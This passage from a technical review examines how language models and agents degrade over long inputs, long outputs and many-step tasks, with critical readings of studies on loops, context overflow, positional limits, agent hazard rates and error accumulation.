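With greedy decoding, Qwen3.8-27B degenerated on 5% of random prompts built from one small model's vocabulary and on 0.09% of those built from another's. For Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, an NVIDIA model, the rates were 5.7% and 0.6%. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller and slightly older model, degenerated on 45% of the first set. Changing the source of the prompts can change a model's rate more than fiftyfold, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often users will see loops, and Eshra and colleagues warn against doing so.

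They also tested two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only for excessive length. GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on about 1.3% of the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, on about 0.03%. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's cases, it used its whole token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text, so outside observers can't tell whether it was looping or just reasoning for a very long time.

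## Benchmarks that vary length, and whether scores drop suddenly or steadily

Long texts also cause failures that are harder to count than loops, such as missed facts and forgotten instructions. Researchers measure these by setting the same kind of task at several lengths and plotting the score against length. These curves compare separate runs, so they can't show a shift within a single run, but they can suggest where to look for one. If models stop working beyond a certain length, a generation that grows past that length could fail partway through.

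### Long inputs

In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models at eight lengths, doubling from 8,000 tokens to a million. The tasks included finding passages, combining scattered facts, tracing links in a graph and learning from labeled examples, mostly with about 100 questions per task at each length. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models' overall scores fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of length, so each doubling lowered a model's score by about the same number of points. The drop per added token therefore shrank as length grew, since going from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens adds eight times as much text as going from 8,000 to 16,000.

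Past 128,000 tokens, the models split into two groups. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost 5 to 15 points by a million tokens, or at most about 5 points per doubling. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 66.4 to 54.4 in the doubling to 256,000 tokens, and GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, fell from 30.1 to 7.0. These drops are probably too large to be noise.

But the drops may be due more to the models' context windows than to their ability to read. When an input was longer than a model's window, the test software cut out the middle and still gave the model the question. Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7 had windows of about 200,000 tokens, so at 256,000 tokens they were missing at least a fifth of the text. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, whose scores declined gradually, accept a million tokens.

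Even a model that made perfect use of the text it could take in would show a sudden drop in score under these conditions. If a model can take in 78% of a text and the answer depends on one randomly placed passage, it can find the answer 78% of the time. If the answer depends on eight separate passages, the model can take in all eight only 14% of the time ($0.78^8$). Overflow could easily explain the 18% fall in Claude Opus 4.5's score. It could explain GLM-4.7's 77% fall only if it lowered scores especially sharply on tasks that need several passages. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that scores beyond 128,000 tokens reflect both real weakness and overflow.

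The overall score can also exaggerate a drop because it is the harmonic mean of three category scores, which stays close to the lowest of them. If all three scores are 60 and one falls to 10, the harmonic mean falls from 60 to 22.5, while an ordinary average falls to about 43.

Differences between tasks also suggest overflow. GLM-5's cumulative score for finding documents that answer a question fell by 81% when the maximum length rose from 128,000 to a million tokens, while its score for learning from examples did not fall. Cutting out the middle of the input would explain this difference, because plenty of examples would remain, but a question would become unanswerable if its one relevant document were removed.

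But Gemini 3.1 Pro shows a milder version of this pattern despite having a window of a million tokens, so the pattern does not prove overflow. Its cumulative retrieval score fell from 85 to 50. Given how the benchmark weights lengths, the model must have averaged about 45 beyond 128,000 tokens. So some models get much worse at finding information in long texts even when they receive the full text. The cumulative scores can't show whether this loss is sudden. They date from May 2026, and the developers of all three leading models have since released newer ones.

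### A claimed threshold at 40 to 50% of the window

In *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, Wang, Min and Zou (2026) claim to have found the exact length at which a model's scores suddenly drop. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 1,000 reading comprehension questions about texts of various lengths. They scored the answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.556 at 40% of the model's 131,072-token window to 0.302 at 50%, and stayed low at greater lengths. They put the threshold at 43.2% of the window.

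They left every text at its natural length to avoid the side effects of cutting or padding, so texts of different lengths also differ in content. Half of the questions came from SQuAD, a collection of short encyclopedia passages, and half from NarrativeQA, which uses whole books and film scripts. Nearly all the good scores at short lengths therefore come from SQuAD, the easier collection. The switch between collections can't explain the reported sudden drop, which lies within the range of lengths that NarrativeQA covers. But books tend to be longer than scripts, so a change from mostly scripts to mostly books could produce a drop even if length had no effect.

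There is also little evidence on either side of the sudden drop. Wang and colleagues say that each tenth of the range held at least 20 samples. The NarrativeQA texts averaged 68% of the window with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so if their lengths followed a bell curve, about 30 of the 500 were between 20% and 40%, and about 50 were between 40% and 50%. The lengths of the short texts are also unclear. The paper says they averaged about 1,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of the window, but places them at 5% to 10%.

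Before looking for the threshold, the researchers discarded every answer that scored exactly 0 or 1. For short factual answers, these are the clear failures and clear successes, and the scoring rule gave a 1 to any response that contained the reference answer. The remaining scores mostly reflect partial overlap in wording, which depends heavily on how wordy the model's answers are.

The search ranges largely determined the result. Four of the five detection methods looked for a peak between 30% and 60% of the window, and the fifth looked between 35% and 55%. Both ranges are centered on 45%, and the five estimates fell between 41.8% and 45%. The first four methods also share the same filtering steps, so their agreement is weak evidence for the estimate.

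The fifth method will report a threshold even where there is none. It divides the texts into 20 bins by length, picks the best-scoring bin in its range, and accepts that bin as the threshold if the next three bins average at least 5% lower. If F1 declined in a straight line from 0.56 for the shortest texts to 0.28 at 95% of the window, the first bin in the range would score best, the next three would average about 6% lower, and the method would report a threshold near 37%.

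None of this shows that Qwen2.5-7B declines smoothly. A fairer test would use the same stories and questions, vary only the amount of irrelevant text around the stories, and cover the whole range of lengths.

### Positions beyond those seen in training

Wang and colleagues support their threshold with a calculation about how the model represents position. Qwen2.5 uses rotary position embedding, as most open models do. Before an attention head compares two vectors, it splits each into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. At position $i$, pair $j$ turns by

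$$i\,\theta_j,\qquad \theta_j=b^{-2j/d}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector, $b$ is a constant called the base, and $j$ runs from 0 to $d/2-1$. The comparison depends only on the difference between the two rotations, and therefore on the distance between the tokens. Each pair returns to its starting angle after $2\pi/\theta_j$ tokens.

The researchers use a single rotation speed of $\theta=0.0001$, which gives a period of about 62,800 tokens, or 48% of the window. They argue that the model cannot distinguish positions beyond this point. But Qwen's published settings use a base of 1,000,000 and vectors of length 128, which give the slowest pair of dimensions a period of about 5 million tokens, nearly 40 times the window. A speed of 0.0001 is roughly right for the slowest pair in older models, which used a base of 10,000.

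Even with the right speed, one repeating pair would not make two positions indistinguishable. The fastest pair repeats about every six tokens in any such model, and the other 63 pairs still distinguish the positions. The calculation also departs from the paper's own formula, which multiplies the period by 0.4 to 0.5. That formula would put the threshold at 19% to 24% of the window.

Training length does set a limit on position. Qwen trained the 7B model on texts of up to 32,768 tokens, a quarter of the advertised window. Over that distance, 40 of the 64 pairs complete at least one full turn, so greater distances produce no new angles for them. The other 24 do reach new angles at greater distances. The slowest turns only 2.3 degrees over 32,768 tokens but 9.3 degrees over the full window. Training did not cover the angles between those two values, so the model's attention scores there can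 be badly wrong.

The usual remedy is to compress the positions. Dividing them all by four makes token 131,072 look like token 32,768, but it also makes neighboring tokens harder to tell apart. YaRN, the method that Qwen recommends, therefore compresses the slow pairs and leaves the fast ones unchanged. With the published settings for the instruction-tuned version of the model, users have to switch YaRN on for long texts. In their experimental setup, Wang and colleagues give the temperature and random seed but don't say whether YaRN was on. If it was off, every text longer than 25% of the window went beyond the distances in training, and poor scores on the longer ones would be expected.

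Position limits and overflow can both cause a sudden shift within one generation. When a text grows past the distances a model was trained on, the model could start to fail at about the same position in every run. A chat application that deletes the oldest messages when the context window fills up can remove the user's instructions between one reply and the next. In either case the shift should depend on the token count, so it is easy to test for.

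### Long answers that lose their structure

Models also fail on long answers that fit well within the context window. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini texts made of unrelated one-syllable nouns and a list of rules such as "replace *lake* with *stone*". The model had to copy each text, making every replacement and changing nothing else. The task requires no knowledge or reasoning, and a program can check each word of the answer. The texts ran from 20 to 10,240 words, with 1 to 256 rules. Even the longest requests used only about a fifth of the model's window, and Kutomanov left out tasks whose correct answer would exceed the output limit, so a cutoff can't be mistaken for a breakdown.

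The study separates three kinds of failure. In the mildest, the model makes a wrong replacement but keeps the structure of the text. In the next, it drops or adds a word in one line and then recovers. In the most serious, the answer loses so much of its structure that the program can no longer match its lines to the correct ones.

Kutomanov fits one law to how often answers collapse and another to where in the answer the collapse begins. The second law is more relevant to this report, because an answer that collapses from its first line doesn't shift partway through.

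Individual replacement errors follow smooth laws. Kutomanov models the log-odds of a correct replacement, which is the logarithm of the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. For a text of $v$ words, the contribution of length and of the word's position $s$ in the answer is approximately

$$\min\{\,\mu(v),\ \lambda-2.67\log_2 s\,\}$$

with a rounded corner where the two parts meet. The first part, $\mu(v)$, is a ceiling set by the length of the text. It is constant up to about 270 words and then drops by 1.6 with each doubling. The second part depends only on how far into the answer the word comes. At the start of an answer the ceiling decides, and later the position does. For the longest texts, the two parts cross at around the 600th word.

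This law is a straight line in log-odds, but it looks much steeper as a percentage. Each doubling of position divides the odds of success by about 14. Suppose the chance of a correct replacement is 99.9% at word 600 and the decline has reached its full slope:

| Word in the answer | Chance of a correct replacement |
|---|---|
| 600 | 99.9% |
| 1,200 | 98.6% |
| 2,400 | 83% |
| 4,800 | 25% |
| 9,600 | 2% |

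Someone who checked only the first and last thousand words would conclude that the model had broken down in between, although the law contains no abrupt change.

The smooth law also doesn't show that individual answers decline smoothly. Kutomanov's statistical model gives each request a single difficulty score that stays the same from the first word to the last. It therefore can't represent an answer that is nearly perfect up to word 3,000 and nearly always wrong after that, and pooling many answers would hide such jumps. All nine requests with 256 rules collapsed, and Kutomanov left them out of the fit on the grounds that they reflect collapse rather than capacity. If Kutomanov left out any other collapsed answers for the same reason, the smooth laws describe only the answers that didn't collapse. Kutomanov has published the data, so other researchers could check whether errors in single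 answers cluster after some point.

The results also show that length is only one source of difficulty. With eight rules, GPT-4o mini got about half of the replacements right when the text had only eight different words, so that every word needed replacing. It got nearly all of them right when the text was longer and had 64 different words. Wang and Sun's PI-LLM test, which Kutomanov reviews, held the length fixed and increased the number of changing values a model had to track. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two values to below 5% with 46. A benchmark that makes texts longer by adding things to remember will therefore overstate the effect of length.

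### Answers that stop, skip or decay

Models fail in more varied ways on ordinary writing tasks. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models for novels, diaries, building plans and code libraries of 5 to 500 sections, and repeated each request five times. No model completed a request for more than 50 sections. Most of the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and several are small.

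Much of this failure is not a shift within the answer. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of 14 sections when asked for 50, and only 10 when asked for 100. In both cases it wrote about 43 words per section, although the 100-section request called for about 200, so it was probably writing too briefly from the start.

Three outputs in the paper by He and colleagues change partway through, at very different speeds. Two of them change within a few tokens. In one, a fantasy story breaks off mid-sentence in its third chapter, and the model writes a question from an imaginary user who wants to know more about the creatures. In the other, the model writes chapters 1 to 10 in order and then skips to chapter 40. The researchers say the model was supposed to be writing a diary in both cases, but both outputs open with a title marker that appears in their prompt for novels and not in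 their prompt for diaries, so this may be a labeling error.

The third output is a novel whose first 18 chapters read normally, according to the researchers. In chapters 19 and 20, the sentences lose their punctuation and most of their small words, leaving strings such as "forward looking optimism prevailed sustaining momentum positive outlook". In chapter 21, the text falls into a loop, endlessly listing phrases like "greatly esteemed" and "highly revered".

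A program that looks for repeated phrases would place the onset in chapter 21, while a reader would place it in chapter 19. Two chapters is a short span compared with the 18 before them, so the change still fits the definition of a regime shift, but a monitor that checked grammar would have had time to react. The paper prints only the first chapter and the last three, so there may also have been a slower decline earlier. A single example also doesn't show how often long texts decay before they loop.

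He et al. attribute the novel's breakdown to "attention collapse", but they report no attention measurements for it. Their published measurements come from diary tasks, where they averaged the attention that the model paid at each token to the parts of the prompt that state its requirements. For about 1,500 tokens in a Qwen2.5-3B run, this average spiked at the start of each diary entry. It then fell to nearly zero as the text began to repeat. In a run by the 7B model, an unusually large spike came just before the model skipped to the last entry.

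The missing spikes may be a result of the loop rather than its cause. Spikes occur when the model starts a new section, so a model stuck repeating itself will not produce any, whatever caused the loop. Attention dilution also tends to lower the average weight on the prompt as a text grows, even when nothing goes wrong. He and colleagues call this evidence correlational.

They suggest that some of the early endings happened instead because the context overflowed and pushed out the prompt. This can't be right for answers of a few hundred words, which are far too short to fill the context window.

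The researchers also compared the model's average hidden state at later points with its state at token 100. For the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity changed as follows:

| Token | Similarity to the state at token 100 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.87 |
| 2,000 | 0.74 |
| 3,000 | 0.64 |
| 4,000 | 0.51 |
| 5,000 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.34 |

They describe the drop from 4,000 to 5,000 tokens as a dramatic collapse. It is the largest drop, but similarity had already been falling by 0.10 to 0.13 per thousand tokens, so the table shows a decline that speeds up and then levels off. The runs in the table are also unusual, because the same model averaged only 445 words on the 100-section task. Any run that reached 10,000 tokens had probably entered a loop.

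The most informative result comes from an experiment in which He and colleagues changed the token probabilities so that the model could not end its answer before the last section, and pushed it toward the next section title once a section was long enough. With these changes, Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of 88 sections and 15,651 words in the 100-section test with greedy decoding. In a separate comparison, the share of repeated three-word sequences fell from 69% to 4%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's tables give conflicting scores for some unmodified models. For Llama-3.1-8B on 100 sections, one table lists length accuracy as 1.7% and another as 48.3%.

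Still, an increase from 10 sections to 88 suggests that the model could have continued and that a few choices at section boundaries ended its answers early. Regular attention spikes also returned, but they would appear whenever the model starts new sections, so they don't show that restored attention kept the text going.

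## Controlled experiments on agents over many steps

An agent's actions change the situation it faces next, so one bad step can spoil a long task. Researchers explain these failures in two rival ways. In one account, every step carries a small chance of a fatal error, and long tasks fail because they have many steps. In the other, an agent can keep only so much in mind, and beyond that limit it loses track of the task. Song and Cai argue that accumulating errors should make success decline gradually as tasks get harder, while a capacity limit should make it drop sharply. Some accounts combine the two. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for example, traces the errors in long reasoning to limited attention capacity.

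A sharp drop in success is weaker evidence for a capacity limit than Song and Cai suggest. Suppose a task takes 40 steps and a single error ruins it. If the chance of an error per step rises from 0.1% to 0.8% to 6.4% as the number of objects doubles from 5 to 10 to 20, success falls from 96% to 73% to 7%, even though the example has no capacity limit. To distinguish a capacity limit from this kind of accumulated error, we need to know how the hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step, changes during a run.

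### A half-life for agents

The simplest possibility is that the hazard rate never changes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this fits data from METR, a research organization that tests agents on tasks and records how long the same tasks take people. With a constant hazard $\lambda$ per minute of human working time, the chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ minutes is

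$$S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}=2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a half-life of 59 minutes, which gives these predictions:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 51 seconds | 99% |
| 19 minutes | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 24% |
| 4 hours | 6% |

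METR estimated the task length for 80% success at 15 minutes, reasonably close to the predicted 19. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

The results for people do not fit a constant hazard rate. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. Ord writes that a constant hazard rate would predict about 6% at 12 hours, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles. Under a constant hazard rate, doubling the length squares the success rate. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction is about 0.4%, and the results for people depart from it even more than Ord's comparison suggests.

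By February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had given up the constant rate for agents as well. Another analyst had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

where $s$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ sets how the hazard changes. It is constant if $\kappa=1$ and falls with time if $\kappa$ is smaller. The estimates were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. This makes a large difference to predictions about reliable performance. For an agent with a half-life of 59 minutes, a $\kappa$ of 0.6 predicts 99% success only on tasks of about 3 seconds, instead of 51. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% length about 20 times longer, so Ord considers all such figures deeply uncertain.

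### Why success curves can't show how runs fail

A falling hazard would mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has worked without failing. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves can't establish this, because they compare different tasks at different lengths. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 10% per minute and the other half 1%. Although no individual run becomes less likely to fail, the hazard implied by the combined curve falls from 5.5% per minute at the start to 1.6% by 30 minutes, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier tasks. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the first paper.

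Zhao shows that a Weibull curve with shape $\kappa$ can come from tasks whose own hazards have any shape $k$ of at least $\kappa$, if the tasks differ in difficulty in the right way. A measured $\kappa$ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

Repeated runs of the same task provide more information, because tasks that differ greatly in difficulty will tend to succeed every time or fail every time. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed is

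$$m_2(t)=S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

so comparing the curves for one run and for two gives $k$. Applied to METR's data, this method found no significant evidence of a falling hazard. For many leading models it indicated a rising one, but that result is fragile. In the newer of METR's two data releases, it held for nine of ten leading models in the main analysis, and for none of the ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured rather than estimated human times.

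The method also assumes that the beginning of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length. Zhao tested this with chains of small calculations, $x_k=a_kx_{k-1}+b_k$, with the values of $a_k$ and $b_k$ in two lists in the prompt. With reasoning switched on, the open model Qwen3-8B attempted each of 100 chains eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48, with the same first 24 steps. In the first experiment, it got those steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long runs. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, got the first 48 steps right 32 percentage points less often when the chain continued to step 96.

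For Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists, even though they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. A model can make more errors early in a long task simply because the task is long. Anyone comparing success rates on short and long tasks could mistake these early errors for a decline during the run.

Zhao also found that errors came faster in the second half of the 48-step chains than in the first. If the error rate had stayed at its first-half level, the share of runs that were correct to the end would have been about 50 percentage points higher. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct value, its error rate returned to the level of a short chain. The restart both shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning, so we can't tell which change helped.

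### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's own record of mistakes is one cause of a rising hazard. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake.

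Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Either the growing length or the growing number of errors could explain this, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. They scored each addition separately, so an incorrect total did not automatically make the next answer incorrect. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Increasing model size reduced the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors.

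This experiment suggests a gradual decline more than a sudden one. A single mistake after 99 correct turns makes up only 1% of the history, so it should do little harm. However, the experiment varied the overall share of errors, and several consecutive mistakes just before the current turn might do more harm than the same number spread over the conversation.

Self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards a model for success rather than for producing the most likely continuation, and because the reasoning from earlier turns is no longer in the context. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. They could ignore those answers in this task because the words were still in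 the conversation and they could add everything up again, whereas an agent that has already edited a file or moved an object has to work from the changed state.

A year later, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) still lists this immunity among the field's findings. But the immunity applies between turns, and within a turn a model reads all of its own reasoning. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined four reasoning models on math problems and found that an early wrong commitment dominated the rest of the text in 89% of their reasoning errors. The early error may have caused the later ones, or the model may never have understood the problem.

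For agents, the best causal evidence comes from Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*. They paused Qwen3-8B partway through simulated household tasks from a benchmark called ALFWorld and inserted failed actions, with their error messages, into its history. The household itself stayed the same, and so did the number of actions the agent had left. For comparison, they inserted neutral turns of equal length. These are the changes in success, in percentage points, with the ranges covering insertions at two points in the run:

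| Turns inserted | Failed actions | Neutral turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.3 to −4.7 | −0.9 to −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 to −6.0 | −3.0 to −3.8 |
| 3 | −8.2 to −8.8 | −5.6 to −5.9 |

The errors themselves lowered performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points, a real but modest effect. With three inserted turns, the extra text lowered it more than the errors in it did. For newer commercial models, the same study reports much larger gaps between runs with and without failed actions. GPT-5.1, for example, completed 81% of the household tasks when none of its actions failed and 33% when at least one did. These gaps don't measure how much the errors hurt performance, because harder tasks lead to both more failed actions and less success.

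Agents also recover from many of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at runs in which an agent recovered from one error and then made another. The agents recovered without help from 57% of the later errors, and from 76% of those of the same type as the first. They may have learned from the first recovery, but some types of error are also easier to fix than others, and an agent that fixes an easy one once will probably do so again. Either way, a first error doesn't usually start an irreversible decline.

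Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, present a mathematical theory that separates error accumulation from error amplification. They find that when models train on short stretches of reasoning, adding training data can worsen errors in long reasoning before it makes long reasoning stable. The theory's sharp transitions occur as the amount of training data and the context length vary, so they separate different models rather than moments in one run.

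### Losing track of the world

Song and Cai's experiments test the capacity account most directly. Besides the puzzle with rooms and containers, they built a navigation task with locked doors and a workflow in which each tool depends on the output of earlier ones. The agent kept a written record of the world's state, updated it after each action and used it to choose the next one.

The main experiment ran the puzzle at 16 settings, combining 5, 10, 20 or 40 things to track with four levels of dependency (the number of conditions that had to hold before the agent could complete a subgoal). Each attempt was limited to 40 steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on every attempt with 5 things to track and on none with 20. With 10, its success rate fell as the level of dependency rose.

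The drop looks especially steep because each size is double the one before. Going from 5 to 20 quadruples the amount to track, and many processes that decline gradually would fail somewhere in that range. The finer scan that put the boundary near 14 doesn't rule out a gradual decline, since any curve that falls from 100% to zero crosses the halfway mark somewhere. The range of sizes over which the fall happens matters more here than where the boundary is. Task length also had a statistically significant effect.

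The choice of the puzzle also favored a sharp result. Song and Cai first tested each environment with ten runs per level of dependency. They required success to change steadily in the same direction for two models, and to drop by at least 20 points between neighboring levels in both. Only the puzzle met these criteria. They set the criteria in advance and used far more runs in the main experiment, so the drop in the puzzle is not due to chance. But because they selected the puzzle for a sharp drop, the size of that drop isn't representative of agent tasks in general. In the navigation task, success depended more evenly on size and dependency.

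Song and Cai conclude that stronger models reach the boundary later. Their estimates don't support this well:

| Model | Things to track at the boundary |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 9.8 |

GPT-4o-mini is the smaller and weaker version of GPT-4o, yet its boundary is higher. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of where the best current agents would fail, or whether they would fail as sharply.

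The order of events within the failed runs is more relevant to sudden shifts. Song and Cai found that in 71% to 78% of runs near the boundary where both the record and the actions failed, depending on the model and task, the record became less than half accurate before the first invalid action. In another 22% to 26%, both happened at the same step. The median lead was two steps for every model and task. This order is partly built in, because the agent chooses its actions from the record, and an accurate record should rarely lead to an invalid action. Still, it shows that the agents first failed at tracking the world, not at choosing what to do.

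The record may also have failed abruptly in some runs, although its average accuracy fell steadily. For GPT-4o-mini on the puzzle, the median lead was two steps, so in at least half of the runs the record had already failed (fallen below 50% accuracy) two steps before the invalid action. The average over all runs at that point was 73%, so the other runs must have averaged more than 96%. Nearly all of those then fell below 50% within the next two steps. This inference assumes that both results cover the same runs, that failed records did not recover, and that the rule for failure used a single step rather than an average over several. Song and Cai could check it by plotting the runs individually.

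A newer model has trouble with the same kind of tracking. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) classified 400 failed GPT-5.4-mini runs by cause. On tasks where objects moved, most failures came from using outdated or mistaken information from earlier in the run, even though the context contained the full history, including the latest evidence. Errors in carrying out a correctly chosen action were uncommon in all four kinds of task. The study supports the idea that tracking fails first, but it could not test for a sharp limit because it did not vary how much the agent had to track.

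### Detecting meltdowns from tool calls

Realistic tasks rarely come with a program that tracks the true state of the world. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tried instead to detect meltdowns from the sequence of tools an agent uses. They wrote 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, divided equally among four lengths, from under 5 minutes to over two hours of human work. Ten open models attempted each task three times with a standard agent program and three times with one that also let them keep notes, for a total of 23,392 runs.

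The rule uses entropy, here a measure of how varied the agent's last five tool calls were. If a fraction $p_i$ of them used tool $i$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

The meltdown onset is the first step at which $H$ exceeds 1.711 bits and has also risen by more than a set amount since five steps earlier. The researchers tuned both thresholds on short tasks, and the required rise came out as zero, so any increase counts. With only five calls in the window, few values of $H$ are possible:

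| Last five tool calls | Entropy in bits | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One tool, five times | 0 | No |
| Two tools, used three times and twice | 0.97 | No |
| Three tools, used twice, twice and once | 1.52 | No |
| Four tools, one of them used twice | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five different tools | 2.32 | Yes |

In practice, the rule raises an alarm when an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls after using a less varied mix. An agent fixing a program might list the files, read one, edit it, run the tests and read the file again. These are sensible steps, but an agent that repeated them for each bug could trigger the rule the first time through. Khanal and colleagues include looping in their definition of a meltdown, but their measure can't detect the simplest loops, because an agent that keeps calling the same tool has an entropy of zero. Their software also ended any run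 in which the agent made the same call with the same inputs three times within six steps, so many loops would have stopped early.

With the standard agent program, the rule flagged these shares of runs:

| Model | Short | Medium | Long | Very long | Success on very long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 4% | 10% | 5% | 19% | 80% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 4% | 7% | 4% | 13% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 2% | 2% | 4% | 80% |
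| GLM-4.5 Air | 1% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 67% |
| Six weaker models | 0–2% | 0–1% | 0% | 0% | 8–56% |

On very long tasks, the median meltdown began at step 17 for DeepSeek V3 and step 24 for MiniMax M2.5. Khanal and colleagues call it a paradox that two of the most successful models melt down most often, and suggest that strong models attempt more ambitious strategies, which sometimes get out of control. A simpler explanation is that strong models use more kinds of tools. DeepSeek V3 failed only 20% of the very long tasks, so if the meltdowns flagged in 19% of runs had all been real and fatal, they would account for nearly all of its failures. Comparing success rates in flagged and unflagged runs of the same task would show whether the flag predicts failure.

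The study also overstates its evidence on the hazard rate. Average success fell from 76% on short tasks to 52% on very long ones, and the study describes this decline as faster than a constant hazard predicts. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. Treating long tasks as four times as long, the study predicts 33% success on them under a constant hazard and observes 22%. But by its own definitions, short tasks take people at most 5 minutes and long ones at least 30, so long tasks are at least six times as long. A factor of six would give a prediction of 19%, and a larger factor would give a lower one. Success therefore fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts when task length is measured in human time.

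The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing even the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Khanal and colleagues see this as a sign that one error leads to another, but it also fits Zhao's finding that longer tasks were harder from early on in the chains of calculations.

### How failures change with task length

Longer tasks may also produce different kinds of failure. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a test set that lengthens tasks by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. The researchers ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and had a language model sort the failures into seven types. The language model's labels agreed well with a human expert's on 40 test cases.

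They describe four of the types as common at any length: misunderstanding the instructions, planning badly, making false assumptions and missing changes in the environment. The other three occur mainly in long runs:

- In catastrophic forgetting, an instruction is still in the context but no longer affects what the agent does. For example, a user tells the agent never to touch the payment tables, and much later it proposes deleting an index on them.
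- In history error accumulation, an early mistake spreads. An agent might forget to exclude deleted records from one table and then base all its later analysis on that table.
- In memory limitation, the information is gone, because the software cut or summarized the earlier text.

The same apparent shift needs a different explanation for each of these types. A memory limitation can cause an abrupt change when the text disappears. An accumulated error may have begun long before the failure becomes visible.

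The researchers conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. However, their main results group failures by domain rather than task length, so they show which failures are common but not how the mix changes with length. Some change is also inevitable, because a five-step task is too short for an agent to forget an instruction from 100 steps earlier.

Success in HORIZON also fell sharply once tasks combined more than a few parts. Such a drop can occur even if the agent handles each part as well as before, because the whole task fails if any part fails.

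## Measurements of persona drift in long conversations

Checking whether a chatbot has left its usual character is much harder than checking whether an agent has lost track of a database, which a program can do. The persona can be a character assigned in the instructions, such as a struggling student, or the default character that the developer trained, usually a polite and cautious assistant. Researchers have tracked both kinds over many turns. Some found a steady decline, others found a plateau, and in one study the shift was nearly complete within the first few steps.

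### Three ways to measure a persona

The simplest method is to ask the model the same questions at intervals. *SPASM* (2026), a system for simulating dialogues, asks about a character's concerns, emotions and motivation at set turns, converts each answer into a vector, and measures its distance from the first answer's vector. Because a question can disturb the conversation, some researchers ask each one in a copy of the conversation, then discard the copy.

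Another method has judges, usually other language models, rate the replies for signs of the character. The third method uses hidden states. If $h$ is the average hidden state over the tokens of a reply, and $v$ is a direction that separates one character from others, the projection

$$p=\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

shows how far the reply lies along that direction. It needs no questions or judges once researchers have found the direction, but it is only as meaningful as the direction itself.

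In practice, all three methods give at most one value per reply. They can show that a persona changed between two replies, but not whether it changed at one sentence or over a thousand words.

### Drift within eight rounds

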